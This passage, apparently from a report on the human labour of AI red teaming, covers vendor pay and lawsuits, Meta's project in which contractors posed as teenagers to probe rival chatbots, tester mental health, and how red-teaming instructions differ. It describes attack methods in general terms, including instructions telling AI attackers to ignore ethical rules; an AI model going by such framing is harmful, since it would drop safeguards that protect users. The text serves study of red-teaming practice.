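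Researchers also need access to the models. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory for breaking its terms of use, because the laboratory's study involved producing and assessing harmful content. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to stop imposing such bans on good-faith researchers. Some interviewees also wanted help from other fields, including better definitions of harm to guide their searches.

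Alvarado Garcia and colleagues go further than most of their interviewees. They recommend building tests around particular communities and situations, such as teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend, and judging whole conversations while they are still in progress. Many interviewees would find this hard to reconcile with the value they place on comparing tests with earlier work, which is harder when a test is designed for one group of users.

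### What the two groups have in common

The keyword lists in China and the borrowed collections in academic work both let testers start quickly and produce a score, but they also draw attention away from harms that the original compilers left out. Neither group of testers had much contact with the people who might suffer those harms. Both groups doubted that software could judge harm reliably, but the academics used it anyway because they had too many replies to read.

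Neither study tested whether pressure from managers or reliance on old collections caused testers to miss particular faults. That would require comparing what different teams found in the same system. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) does support the point about timing. Based on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, it found that organisers let the public evaluate only systems that were already built. It also recommends that red teams examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model itself.

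By 2026 some practitioners were more concerned with how to supervise automated tools than with whether to use them. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four people who assess AI systems in online retail. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one of them said. The four wanted to see what the agents had tested, rerun a successful attack after a fix, and know whether the agents' methods were up to date. One worried that AI-written prompts would drift towards the average. These requests are more specific than the complaints from China, but they come from only four people in one industry.

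Park and colleagues also found that inexperienced testers may trust such tools too readily. They had 71 students attack a shopping assistant for 12 minutes on their own and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. The average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. However, the students decided what counted as a success and could see the agents' verdicts when they had help, so part of the increase may come from a greater readiness to count an attack as successful. When an agent flagged a failure, the students chose the same category 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

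## Contractors who test for other companies: Scale AI and Covalen

Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China worked for firms that test other companies' AI systems. Large American developers also buy testing from outside vendors. Scale AI, a San Francisco vendor, runs a freelance platform called Outlier and a red team office in Texas. Covalen, in Dublin, supplies workers to Meta.

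Both companies also sell other kinds of data work, such as labelling material that developers use to train models. Most evidence about their workers' pay and contracts covers all their data work, not only red teaming.

### From the developer to the tester

A developer that wants a model tested typically agrees with the vendor on the kinds of harm to look for and the number of prompts to write. The vendor finds the testers, gives them instructions, checks what they write and delivers the results.

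Some vendors recruit freelancers through their own platforms. *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (Nieman Lab, 2025) describes how an Outlier recruiter messaged Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate who had never heard of the company. A vendor can also use a staffing firm, which legally employs the workers and handles their pay and benefits while the vendor directs their work. Scale uses HireArt this way.

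A tester with a complaint may not know which company can resolve it. The developer decides what to test, the vendor assigns the tasks and the staffing firm pays the wages. Testers can also lose their jobs if the developer ends its contract with the vendor.

### Freelance work on Outlier

In April 2025 Scale reported on its *Company Updates & Technology Articles* page that hundreds of thousands of people had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in total through Outlier since 2023. These figures are too vague for an exact average, but if 300,000 people had shared $300 million, the average would be $1,000 each over about two years. Outlier therefore seems to have been occasional work for most people, though some may have earned far more.

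One freelancer told Business Insider in April 2025 that red teaming paid $55 an hour. That is more than three times the $15 minimum that Anthropic's crowdworkers could expect in 2022, and about a third of what Anthropic now offers a red team engineer. This is one person's rate, and a freelancer's income also depends on how many hours of work the platform offers.

Testers may also do some work unpaid. Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale from New York, sued the company and HireArt in May 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* reports her allegation that each task had a time allowance and that workers were not paid for time beyond it. Under such a rule, a tester who spent 90 minutes on a task with a one-hour allowance at $55 an hour would earn about $37 an hour. This would discourage testers from spending extra time on an attack that had almost succeeded.

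Another lawsuit concerns work closer to red teaming. In January 2025 six people who had worked on Outlier sued Scale over what they called severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*, on a website that tracks such cases. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by the law firm King & Siegel, describes a suit by Outlier workers who said Scale had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Writing such prompts is a large part of red teamers' work, even when a project isn't called red teaming.

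A Scale spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company would defend itself against what she called inaccurate claims in these lawsuits. She said that feedback from contributors, the company's word for these workers, was "overwhelmingly positive", that Scale's teams worked to ensure fair pay and support, and that people valued the flexible hours. Flexible hours benefit someone with another job or a child at home, but they matter less to a person who depends on the platform to pay rent.

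### Contractor or employee

The largest dispute is over whether Scale's contributors were really independent contractors. California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and repayment of work expenses. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale, HireArt and several executives in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks overran and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice.

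California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things:

- The worker is free of the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

A vendor that sells testing would find it especially hard to show that testing is outside its usual business. Even a security consultant with a dozen other clients might therefore count as the vendor's employee, unless one of the law's exemptions applied.

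Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case while denying liability, and a San Francisco court gave the agreement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel put the number of workers in the thousands. If there were 10,000, an equal share would be $1,250 before legal fees.

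The case was settled, so no court decided whether the contributors were employees. King & Siegel sees the payment as a sign that vendors would struggle to meet California's test. The firm may well be right, but it represents workers in such cases and invites readers to become clients.

The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's pay and working conditions. Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025) reports that the inquiry began under President Biden and ended in May 2025, and that Scale was "pleased with the update". Gazetteer SF connects the decision to looser enforcement on contract work under President Trump. The closure does not show whether Scale complied with the law.

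### Job cuts and the Texas red team

Scale's contributors also depend on its relations with developers. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, gaining a large stake in a company that served its competitors. A month later, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors, according to *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025). The interim chief executive blamed changes in demand. Jackson adds that Scale had reportedly been losing customers since the investment. The layoff figures are for the whole company, not its red team specifically.

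Scale still has a red-teaming business, and its 2026 job listing for an *Area Manager, Red Team* describes a much more conventional workplace than Outlier. The manager works on site at Scale's Red Team & Safety Center in Southlake, Texas, and oversees about 30 to 45 contributors, including two to four campaign leads. The manager chooses testers for projects by skill and availability, trains newcomers, reviews performance, starts disciplinary action, and advises on content rules and the subjects under test.

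Scale expects the manager to hold weekly individual feedback sessions with campaign leads and contributors. At half an hour each, these would take 15 to 22.5 hours a week. Testers would then have far more contact with a supervisor than Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers had, though in practice the sessions may be shorter or the leads may hold some of them.

HireArt handles the contributors' employment, and Scale's manager works with HireArt on timecards, paid leave and benefits. This suggests that the Texas testers are employees of the staffing firm, not freelancers. The manager is a full-time Scale employee, and Scale gives company shares to staff in eligible roles. Scale would like candidates for the manager's job to know about "co-employment considerations", which arise when two firms might both count as a worker's employer. They matter here because HireArt is the formal employer, but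 Scale assigns the testers' work and evaluates how well they do it.

The qualifications also differ from those for Anthropic's red team engineer. Scale evidently sees this kind of red teaming as closer to content moderation than to computer security. It requires two years in red teaming, content safety or a similar field, and a year of managing people, but it doesn't require programming skills or experience of breaking into computer systems. It welcomes a background in content moderation or outsourced services, and warns that the work may involve sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing text, pictures, video and sound.

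### Adults posing as teenagers

Covalen's best-known testing project, which it managed for Meta under the internal name Cannes, targeted Meta's competitors. In June 2026 the technology magazine WIRED reported that hundreds of contractors had opened accounts as made-up users under 18 and tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises WIRED's findings, which came from internal documents and interviews with five people who knew the project.

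The contractors sent messages and pictures that the chatbots' safety systems should have handled with care or refused, then copied the replies into spreadsheets. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round that finished in August 2025. With 300 testers, that would be an average of about 150 each. The project was still active on 21 April 2026.

WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more were about eating disorders. At least 239, or about 6%, involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in trouble, such as a pregnant 13-year-old. Another spreadsheet listed the false names, birth dates, email addresses and passwords.

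Former contractors found the work alarming. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini on suicide, sex* quotes one who had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't" and said that colleagues expected to get into trouble. Some feared that a chatbot might respond with sexual material about children and that they would then have helped to create or store it. The contractors had evidently done the work without being sure it was legal. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED concluded that the material was neither solicitation of child sexual abuse material nor illegal obscenity.

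Meta did not deny the project. A spokesperson called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots safe and suitable for young people. Meta also said that it does not train its models on results from testing competitors. Covalen did not answer WIRED's request for comment, but one of its internal documents described the project as safety benchmarking that produced data for "model comparison and compliance". The documents did not show whether or how Meta used the replies.

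### Consent and terms of use

There are good reasons to pose as a teenager when testing a chatbot and not to tell its owner. A service may treat a 14-year-old's account differently from an adult's, so a tester with an adult account could miss the failures that matter most. A company that knew about the test could also prepare for it. It is also common to compare competing chatbots. The Next Web cites an earlier Business Insider report that contractors working on Google's Bard compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's.

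Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the first DEF CON exercise, reviewed a sample of the prompts for WIRED. She agreed that a large set of prompts about young people's safety could be useful for comparing chatbots, but did not accept that a project lasting months, with false child accounts and no disclosure to the companies, was standard practice. She called it a "governance gray zone" in which safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

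None of the three companies had authorised the tests. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing, attempts to get around safeguards and the use of its outputs to build competing models. Google and Character.AI have related rules. Character.AI said the project had broken its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google's review of the sample suggested that Gemini had followed its safety policies, but the company said it lacked the information to decide whether the testers had broken its terms.

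Meta's assurance about training addresses only part of the concern about competition. A developer can learn from a rival's replies without training on them, for example by noticing which requests the rival refuses and changing its own rules. That could make both products safer or merely save the developer some research.

The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed for uninvited testers would probably not have covered Cannes, because it depends on testers reporting the flaws they find, and Meta told none of its rivals about the testing. If a rival's chatbot gave dangerous advice to a tester posing as a 13-year-old in August 2025, its owner could not use that test to fix the fault.

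Meta had commissioned the tests and Covalen managed them, but the contractors opened the accounts, so it was their actions that could break the terms. Clear written rules about who bears that risk, like the rules of engagement in computer security, would have addressed at least some of their fears.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and children's safety that covered companies including Meta, OpenAI and Google. The inquiry began before WIRED's report, so it was not a response to Cannes.

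### Strikes and redundancies at Covalen

Covalen and its workers were already in dispute. The company had announced 420 job losses in November 2025 but later reduced the number, finding other posts for about 100 people, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Union members went on strike in January 2026. The Communications Workers’ Union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) lists union recognition, working conditions and collective bargaining as the issues.

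On 27 April, six days after the last date on which WIRED found Cannes active, Covalen told staff that 720 more jobs were at risk. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that more than 500 of them were in AI annotation, which means labelling data for AI and similar work. Covalen then employed about 2,000 people at its Dublin site, so more than a third of them could lose their jobs. The news reports do not connect the cuts with Cannes or show how many of its testers were affected.

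Sources explain the Covalen job cuts differently. A union official said in The Irish Times' *Meta contractor Covalen plans to make 700 workers redundant at Dublin operation* (2026) that Meta was ending vendor contracts to pay its AI bills. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large job cuts, attributes the job losses to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation. Eurofound's explanation fits the moderators better than the 500 annotators.

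Covalen offered the workers it was cutting much less redundancy pay than Meta reportedly gave its own staff. Covalen offered only what Irish law requires, which goes to people with at least two years' service. About 400 of those losing their jobs would get nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026). Meta was laying off 350 of its own Irish staff at the time, reportedly with 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. On those terms, someone with one year of service would get 18 weeks' pay from Meta and nothing from Covalen.

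A Meta rule also made it harder for Covalen's workers to find new jobs. People who leave one Meta contractor must wait six months before working on a Meta project at another. The union said that recruiters had approached some workers and then turned them down after learning where they had worked. Industry sources replied that such rules are standard and that people can join another contractor immediately if they work for a different client. But according to the union, Meta projects account for much of the available work.

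Union members held another one-day strike on 15 May. Covalen declined to attend talks at the Workplace Relations Commission, the Irish state body that helps settle employment disputes. In The Irish Times' *Redundancy rules ‘worthless’ if Meta contractor can simply ignore them, says union* (2026), the company said it was consulting and supporting the affected teams, following the required procedures and offering all employees a well-being service.

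### Pay and insecurity in other data work

Evidence from other countries mostly concerns labellers and content moderators, not red teamers. Tech Policy Press interviewed Grace, a Kenyan worker whom the outsourcing company Sama laid off after more than ten years. She earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, or about $230. The freelancer on $55 an hour would earn that in a little over four hours. Their living costs and jobs differed, but the gap is wide enough that an average wage for "data workers" would reveal little about what either of them earned.

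Some workers have trouble getting paid. One woman told AFP, the French news agency, that an employer owed her about $900 for three months' work after a change to its payroll software. She could not name the company because of a non-disclosure agreement. An association of data labellers in Kenya was considering legal action against Remotasks, another Scale platform, because workers said it had cut off their access in March 2024 without paying them. Scale replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task.

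Secrecy makes such disputes hard for outsiders to assess, and it also affects red teamers. The former Cannes contractors spoke to WIRED anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss the project.

Telus International, a Canadian company, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after losing its contract to moderate content for Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), the minority union FIST asked a court on 15 September 2026 to cancel the layoffs. FIST alleges that they were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those laid off had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

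## Psychological harm to testers and ways to reduce it

The contractors who posed as teenagers for Meta's Cannes project had to write distressing messages as well as read the replies. Content moderators, who review material on online platforms and remove what breaks the rules, normally see only what other people have made. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this difference creates separate risks to red teamers' mental health.

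### Playing the wrongdoer

Pendse and colleagues call this work interactional labour. The tester plays a malicious user, imagines who could be hurt, gets the model to produce harmful material, records it and starts again. A tester checking for racist output may have to learn the coded language of white supremacists and use it convincingly.

Testers may suffer moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Litz and colleagues described it in war veterans. Content moderators can suffer it from witnessing harmful material, but red teamers have also helped produce such material. According to a related theory, people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be. For example, a tester who writes a very persuasive threat may wonder what that talent reveals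 about their character.

A tester who writes a threat knows that nobody will receive it and that the purpose is to protect people. Knowing this may prevent the harm, but most of the evidence on whether it does comes from activities other than red-teaming.

### Evidence from moderators, soldiers and simulations

Moderators are the best-studied comparison. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used clinical questionnaires to assess 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller American group. In both samples, about 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the one for depression. The American study also included data labellers and technology-support workers, who did not expect to see much graphic material. In clinical interviews, the moderators were about eight times as likely as this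 group to have a current mood disorder, but the American study had only 45 participants in total, so that ratio is imprecise.

Besides the amount of disturbing material, habitual negative thoughts, other stress and a tendency to cope by avoidance predicted worse symptoms. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were also more depressed. Depression could make a workplace look worse, so this does not prove that a better culture would help.

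Estimates for moderators also vary widely. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. Gauthier and colleagues cite one by the same lead researcher in which 53% of 167 reached a clinical level. The surveys may differ in their samples and thresholds. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for red teamers, because moderators often look at recordings of real abuse for most of the working day. Their symptoms are good evidence that repeated exposure can do harm, but they don't show what further harm red teamers may suffer from playing the abuser.

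Pendse and colleagues draw on research on people who have taken part in violence. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. This supports the idea that taking part matters, but killing a person is different from typing a message to a machine.

In a virtual reality experiment, Slater and colleagues asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. In the version most like a chat window, where she communicated only by text, their reactions were weaker but still above resting levels. This suggests that knowing the victim is artificial does not fully protect the person causing the harm. However, the experiment measured stress during a short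 session, not guilt weeks later. The learner also appeared to suffer, whereas a chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions does not.

Testers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of harm. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that red teaming took "a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember an image of a severed head for far too long. Such accounts show that the work can distress people, but not how often, because testers who felt fine have less reason to write an article. Anthropic's survey found little distress, but it covered people who reviewed attacks, not those who wrote them.

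### What red teamers reported in the AURA study

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked moderators, data labellers and red teamers about their work. They surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023, and later discussed their findings with 14 people in workshops. Only nine of the 67 survey respondents did any red teaming, so one person's answer could change a percentage for red teamers by 11 points. Five of the nine also did other content work.

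The red teamers spent less time with harmful material than the others. They spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, and their median unbroken stretch was an hour and a half a day. Most of the full group of 67 spent 30 to 40 hours a week, with a median unbroken stretch of three and a half hours. The red teamers' material was at least as varied. Eight of the nine dealt with misinformation, compared with about half of the full group, and eight dealt with hate speech and with self-harm.

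Survey respondents rated their sleep from 1 to 5 and how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts from 1 to 7. Sleep averaged 3.46, between fair and good, and the frequency of unwanted thoughts averaged 2.56, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. People who worked longer without a break tended to report worse sleep. The correlation was 0.43, so unbroken hours accounted for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in sleep ratings, though they may not have caused it.

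Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on AURA for their list of red teamers' symptoms, which includes poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. But AURA reports these symptoms for content workers as a whole, without separate results for the nine red teamers.

The interviews, seven of which were with red teamers, give more detail about what set the work apart. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there wrote, then brought that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another tester preferred to send prompts from a prepared list because they found it reassuring not to have invented the prompts themselves.

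Participants in the workshops strongly agreed that harmful content caused psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the three problems, out of eleven, that they endorsed least. Only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence about red teamers, but it is a reason not to assume that moral injury is common.

All the survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 of the 67 had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One tester did not feel affected enough to go, and another interviewee said the sessions were not open to vendors' staff. More than three-quarters of the respondents were full-time employees, and the study did not reach people who had already quit. Freelancers without this support could be worse off, even if they do the work less often.

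### Distress before and after one session

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest measurements from red teamers themselves. They gave their 20 Korean testers psychological questionnaires before and after the testers probed chatbots for prejudice against the testers' own universities. They report the changes as Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is considered large.

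The testers' distress, rated from 0 to 100, increased (d = 1.08), as did their negative emotions (d ≈ 1.0). They also became more conscious of the stigma (d = 0.71) and thought less well of their own group's standing (d = 0.47). Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not clearly change. Some felt that the chatbot was expressing what society secretly thought of them, which made its insults harder to dismiss.

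Testers could be hurt whether their attacks succeeded or failed. One tester felt proud that an attack had worked but saddened by the chatbot's reply. Others were relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them. But a tester whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get the chatbot to agree that students like him were inferior. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisers also count a good reply as an achievement, so that testers do not have to hope for an insult.

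These changes happened despite unusually careful precautions. The researchers excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested the task might revive a trauma, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and had people trained in counselling psychology watch for distress. Afterwards they offered a guided breathing exercise and information about free counselling. But the testers filled in the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise, so their scores don't reflect any effect it had. The study had no comparison group or follow-up, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from attacking one's own group and how long it lasted.

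No published figure appears to exist for the share of red teamers who are psychologically harmed by the work, and no 2026 study seems to have tested any protection by giving it to some red teamers and not others. A useful survey would use the same clinical questionnaires as Gauthier and colleagues and cover several hundred current and former red teamers, along with coworkers who do not handle harmful material.

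Testers can also suffer stress from causes other than harmful content. *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a 2026 Financial Times story, reports that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute were on sick leave because of stress. It attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fear of what AI might do. More time might help these testers, but blurring images would not.

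### Protections borrowed from other professions

Pendse and colleagues matched each part of red teaming with a profession that faces a similar difficulty and asked how its members cope.

| Profession | Shared difficulty | Protections suggested for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing people whose values they reject | Steps for leaving the role after a session; group discussion of how it felt; a separate account or chat application for attacks |
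| Therapists | Facing a supply of problems that never ends | Varied assignments; seeing each task as part of a larger effort |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes in detail | Limits on exposure based on personal warning signs; rituals before and after work; a staff member who knows the job and its culture |
| Content moderators | Seeing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller images and no sound; paid support from experienced peers; counselling kept separate from the employer; news of what their findings changed |

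Actors call the first of these steps de-roling. After a performance, they do something that reinforces who they are apart from the character. One method is to think of the character as another person and work out which traits are the character's and which are their own. A tester who had spent an hour playing a harasser could do the same, then log out of the account used for the attacks. Actors have good reason to take de-roling seriously, because some who played depressed patients for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives.

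Conflict photographers monitor their exposure to disturbing images. Some picture themselves putting on a raincoat before they start work. Each photographer learns their own signs of overexposure, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the value of journalism or feeling sick. For red teamers, the equivalent signs might include poor sleep or a growing belief that testing makes no difference.

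Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these protections on red teamers and cite nobody who has. The separate account alone seems especially unlikely to protect testers, since the Cannes contractors worked under false names and still found the project alarming. The evidence for these protections is mixed even in the professions they come from. In one survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those whose employers offered mental health services. But moderators who used the services did not differ significantly in distress from those who didn't. The services may have been poor, or the most distressed moderators may have been the ones who used them.

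Some protections could also interfere with the testing. An AURA interviewee warned that people who become hardened to harmful material may judge it less well. Varied assignments avoid this problem, but they move testers away from subjects they know. Discussing how the work felt has no obvious drawback for the quality of testing, though testers under a non-disclosure agreement would need to know that they are allowed to do it. Pendse and colleagues think many agreements may not cover emotional experiences, but a contractor would be wise to get written confirmation.

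Employers must also decide who receives the worst material. A tester in AURA wanted people from many backgrounds on the team but worried about the long-term effect on testers of seeing offensive claims about their own groups. Assigning material by identity can cause harm in other ways, as when the Chinese retailer gave its pornographic material to women.

### Tools that limit exposure

Respondents to the AURA survey rated controls for video and audio speed the most useful of 17 tools, followed by automatic checks and automatic warnings. People with long unbroken exposure found blurring images or hiding faces more useful than others did. One interviewee needed images in black and white, while another wanted them unfiltered to understand the context. Twenty-four of the 67 respondents could turn off video but never did.

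Workers wanted tools they could adjust to their own sensitivities. They also suggested AI-generated samples to show recruits what the job involved, breaks adapted to each worker's state, and a display of the good their work had done. Several objected to employers measuring productivity by hours or by the number of items reviewed. Taking severity into account as well would put less pressure on someone who had just dealt with the worst item of the day.

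Most of these tools were designed for moderators, who review harmful material that already exists. Blurring helps someone testing an image generator, but only after they have imagined the picture and described it in words. Muting the sound, one of the protections moderators like most, is impossible when the tester has to judge how a voice assistant speaks.

Prepared prompts address the problem more directly because they spare testers from inventing cruelty, but they also limit the search to what somebody else has already thought of. Pendse and colleagues expect automation to take over familiar attacks and leave human testers with stranger and more disturbing ones. Testers' average hour of exposure might then become worse even if their total hours fell.

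### Warning crowdworkers before a task

Crowdworkers seldom get counselling, colleagues or adjustable tools, so a warning may be their only protection. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks involving sensitive content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Nine had designed tasks in which workers write adversarial prompts. The researchers asked each person to describe a real task in detail, in interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes.

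The designers had no common standard for when or how to warn people. One assumed that crowdworkers were already used to the internet's worst material, while another reviewed samples with colleagues to agree on what was acceptable. Some thought an accurate description of the task was enough warning. Others added keywords such as "toxicity", mentioned that the content "might" be sensitive, or said outright that it could cause fear and depression.

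Designers often learned about harm only afterwards. One worker told a designer that a task had given him PTSD. Another designer stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, although they were the most likely to have found the task upsetting. A designer got around this by making a survey appear when someone tried to leave.

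Few designers faced consequences for leaving out a warning. One said their company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone who ignored them. All the academics said their universities' ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

In *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers helped design warnings. The researchers held separate hour-long sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three representatives of two platforms, so that workers could speak freely. Participants described their ideal warning, then criticised and changed mock-ups that varied in three ways.

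| What varied | Least | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the warning | A general label such as "sensitive" | The category of content, its format and keywords | Examples and a severity scale |
| Workers' control | No way to opt out | Informed consent | Filters for particular kinds of content |
| Designers' control | The platform's standard wording | Warnings they write themselves | Warnings written with AI suggestions |

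Workers generally wanted specific warnings. The word "sensitive" did not help much because some designers took it to mean private information and others took it to mean anything that might upset somebody. Some workers wanted filters that block whole categories, while others feared losing income and preferred to decide task by task. Filters also depend on people knowing their limits, and one worker discovered hers only after watching a violent fight.

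One platform representative proposed giving workers the odds of seeing a certain kind of harmful content, for example 1 in 100. Such a figure would need careful wording, because if it applied to each item independently, a worker who reviewed 200 items would have an 87% chance of seeing that content at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Odds would also suit reviewing better than red teaming, since red teamers are trying to produce the harmful content.

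### Informing workers and filling tasks

Designers in both studies worried that honest warnings would discourage people from taking part. Some also thought a detailed warning would influence participants' answers. For example, a researcher who wants spontaneous reactions to biased job advertisements may not want to announce that the advertisements are biased. One designer in *Locating Risk* left a platform's sensitivity filters off because the study needed people who would react strongly.

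Other designers expected warnings to improve the data. They thought that workers unprepared for a painful question might type a single word and move on, and that a designer with a good reputation could attract more careful workers. The concern that warnings influence answers is reasonable for some surveys, but it hardly applies to red teaming, because a person told to make a chatbot write hate speech already knows the task involves hate speech.

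Neither study tested whether warnings reduce distress, discourage participation or change the quality of answers. A platform could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning workers different warnings and comparing how many started, how many finished and how they felt the next day. Asking how they felt matters because, as Qian and colleagues note, research on social media suggests that warnings can make some people more anxious before they see the content.

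Pay can lead people to accept harmful material despite a clear warning. One worker earned about $12.50 an hour for this kind of task, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some designers were willing to pay more, but one feared that a higher rate would tempt people to accept material they could not handle. Another suggested not advertising the extra pay, which would avoid the temptation but also hide some of the terms from workers. A platform representative made a better suggestion, which was to let people choose between a harmful question and several harmless ones for the same total pay. This would work only if the platform had enough harmless tasks.

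Losing pay can also keep workers from stopping a task. A designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that leaving early would not count against them, but they would still lose their pay. In the second study, one worker said she saw no option but to finish a task that had become distressing. Several workers wanted to be paid for the part they had completed. At least one designer agreed, and said that answers from people who stopped early would still be useful.

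## Instructions and personas: two studies of support for testers

Testers need to know what to look for, and they may need help inventing attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google, compares different written instructions for the same task. AI models carried out every attack in that experiment. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to help testers with personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people that shape the prompts. Eleven people tried the persona tool, but all of them used it after two other methods.

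### How instructions differ

Feffer's team reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 done by people and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways.

| What differs | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to more than 500 words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| Definition of harm | None, a single line, or a list of categories with criteria for each |
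| Expertise | No requirement, up to a professional licence |
| Target | A chatbot in a chat window, or an AI agent that the tester reaches through a programming interface |
| Conduct | Strict limits, no limits, or orders to ignore ethics |
| Role | Writing prompts only, or separate jobs of attacking, judging and reporting |
| Scoring | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, or a number that guides the next attack |
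| Form of the results | Free text or a fixed template |
| Time and attempts | 30 minutes to two weeks, sometimes with a cap on the number of messages |
| Schedule | Everyone together, or each tester whenever it suits |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to help make AI safe; for AI attackers, reward signals or orders |

Two organisations can therefore test the same system for the same harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common.

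Organisers usually give human testers a goal, sometimes with suggested topics, and often a list of things they must not do. In one exercise, security professionals were allowed to restart machines but not to delete data. Instructions for AI attackers tend to start by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and many add that no law or ethical rule applies. The difference makes sense because a person might damage a real system and an AI attacker might refuse to start.

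The review could include only instructions that organisations had made public. Some organisations keep theirs private to prevent misuse, and written instructions leave out whatever organisers tell testers during a live event.

### The same task in 45 versions

In psychology, a "framing effect" occurs when people respond differently to the same problem because it is worded differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people can make different choices when mathematically identical options are described in different ways. Feffer's team expected the wording of red-teaming instructions to matter in a similar way.

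The researchers started with five real texts that organisers had written for people. One was Anthropic's text for its 2022 crowdworkers, and another came from the Korean study by Kim and colleagues. The other three were from a Meta exercise on offensive chatbots, a Gray Swan exercise for security professionals and a contest involving the UK's AI Security Institute. The shortest had 73 words and the longest 373.

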